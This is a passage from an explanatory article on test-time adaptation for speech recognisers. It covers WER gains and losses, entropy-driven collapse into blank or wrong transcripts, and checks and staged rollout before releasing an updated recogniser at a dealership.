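| Revised entropy method | Whisper Base | Six non-native accents | 19.4% | 16.2% | Ten rounds of 16 transcripts per utterance |

Small or old recognisers improve the most. The revised entropy method cut the WER of Whisper's large model only from 8.5% to 7.6% on speech with added noise. But strong recognisers can gain more in harsh conditions. SLM-TTA cut WER from 32.7% to 26.3% on speech with simulated echo and noise.

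Some of the gain doesn't require adaptation. For the small Whisper model, searching over 16 possible transcripts instead of one lowered WER on noisy speech from 27.4% to 24.7%, and adaptation lowered it further to 23.2%. On Polish, the wider search gave a lower WER than adaptation (22.1% against 23.2%), so it is worth trying first.

Most of these tests used audiobooks with computer-added noise. The accent collections contain real accents but mostly prepared sentences. Adaptation helped with both simulated and real noise in CHiME-3, where E-BATS reduced WER from 17.8% to 14.9% on the simulated part and from 50.7% to 33.1% on the real part. Unlike Amazon's work with ILASR, none of these experiments followed a service's callers from month to month. They are evidence that adaptation can help in a noisy room, but they did not test whether it keeps a deployed recogniser accurate for a year.

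### When certainty makes errors worse

The entropy formula doesn't include the correct transcript, so a recogniser can lower its entropy by becoming more certain of a wrong answer. It can reach zero most easily by writing nothing or repeating one letter. When Dong and colleagues used entropy as the only target on a mixed CHiME-3 stream, 37.5% of the transcripts were blank or contained a single character, and WER rose from 34.2% to 49.6%. When they also kept the recogniser's internal signals close to those for clean speech, the share of such transcripts fell to 0.6% and WER to 25.5%.

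If the recogniser carries such changes forward, each bad update becomes the starting point for the next. On Common Voice, a method that never reset raised WER from 36.8% to 135.0%. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, call this model collapse. They point out that complete resets on a fixed schedule also erase useful learning, which may explain why, in the fast–slow experiment, resetting every 50 utterances did worse than not resetting.

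Resetting the model after every utterance doesn't stop adaptation from making a confident mistake worse within an utterance. Fang and colleagues picked the 100 noisy utterances on which Whisper Tiny was most confident. Its WER was 83.6% on these, compared with 45.1% on the whole noisy set. An entropy-based method that resets after every utterance raised the WER on those 100 to 122.4%, while ASR-TRA lowered it to 45.2%. This is a small sample from a weak recogniser in heavy noise, but it shows that a recogniser can be highly confident in very inaccurate transcripts.

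New product names run into the same problem. Suppose a caller says "Kestrio" and the recogniser gives "crest rio" 60%, "kestrel" 39% and "kestrio" 1%. If it could adjust the score of each option directly, lowering the entropy would change an option's score in proportion to

p × (log(p) + H)

The entropy is 0.72, so the result is positive only for options with a probability above 49%. The score for "crest rio" rises, and the scores for the other two options, including the correct one, fall. Real adaptation changes shared weights, so it could still help if noise had hidden a name the recogniser could already recognise. But the audio and the recogniser's predictions contain no information about how the manufacturer spells its new car's name. The spelling has to come from another source, such as a list of names supplied with the call.

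### Checks before and after release

ILASR tests its recogniser after every round of training and returns to the previous version if WER has risen. Engineers then validate the final version in more detail before release. Amazon can also run several copies with different training settings at once, which makes it more likely that at least one improves.

The outcome of such a rule depends heavily on the test speech. Testing only on general requests from 2018–19 would have led to rejecting the ILASR update trained on new speech alone, while testing only on newly common phrases would have hidden its forgetting. The dealership therefore needs to run the old and new recognisers on both its fixed set and its rolling set, and compare WER for each group of callers.

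Comparing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the dealership checks 20 groups, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It could set a larger permitted rise for small groups and use fresh recordings to re-test any group that fails. Repeatedly picking the version that scores best on one test set also inflates that version's score, so the final check should use recordings that were not used for the earlier choices.

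Even a careful test can miss a problem that appears only on live calls, so the company should release the new recogniser gradually. It might send a random 1% of calls to the new version, then 10%, then all of them. Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of callers, so the company can compare how often callers repeat themselves or ask for a person. The 1% stage can quickly reveal a crash or blank transcripts, but it includes too few calls to quickly reveal lower accuracy for a small group of callers. If the dealership gets 1,000 calls a day and 5% are from Scottish callers, the 1% stage includes about one Scottish caller every two days.

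Rollback means returning to the old version when something goes wrong. The company has to keep the old recogniser together with its speech detector, name lists and settings, since changing any of these can change accuracy. It should also keep testing the old version on new calls, because that version may no longer be safer if the phone company has replaced the line since the last release.

Adaptation during use makes these checks harder, because the weights that transcribe a call differ slightly from the ones engineers tested. Resetting the weights after every call limits how far they can change. A recogniser that keeps changes from one call to the next needs automatic checks while it runs, such as an alarm when blank or repetitive transcripts become more common. It also needs a saved copy of the original weights to return to.
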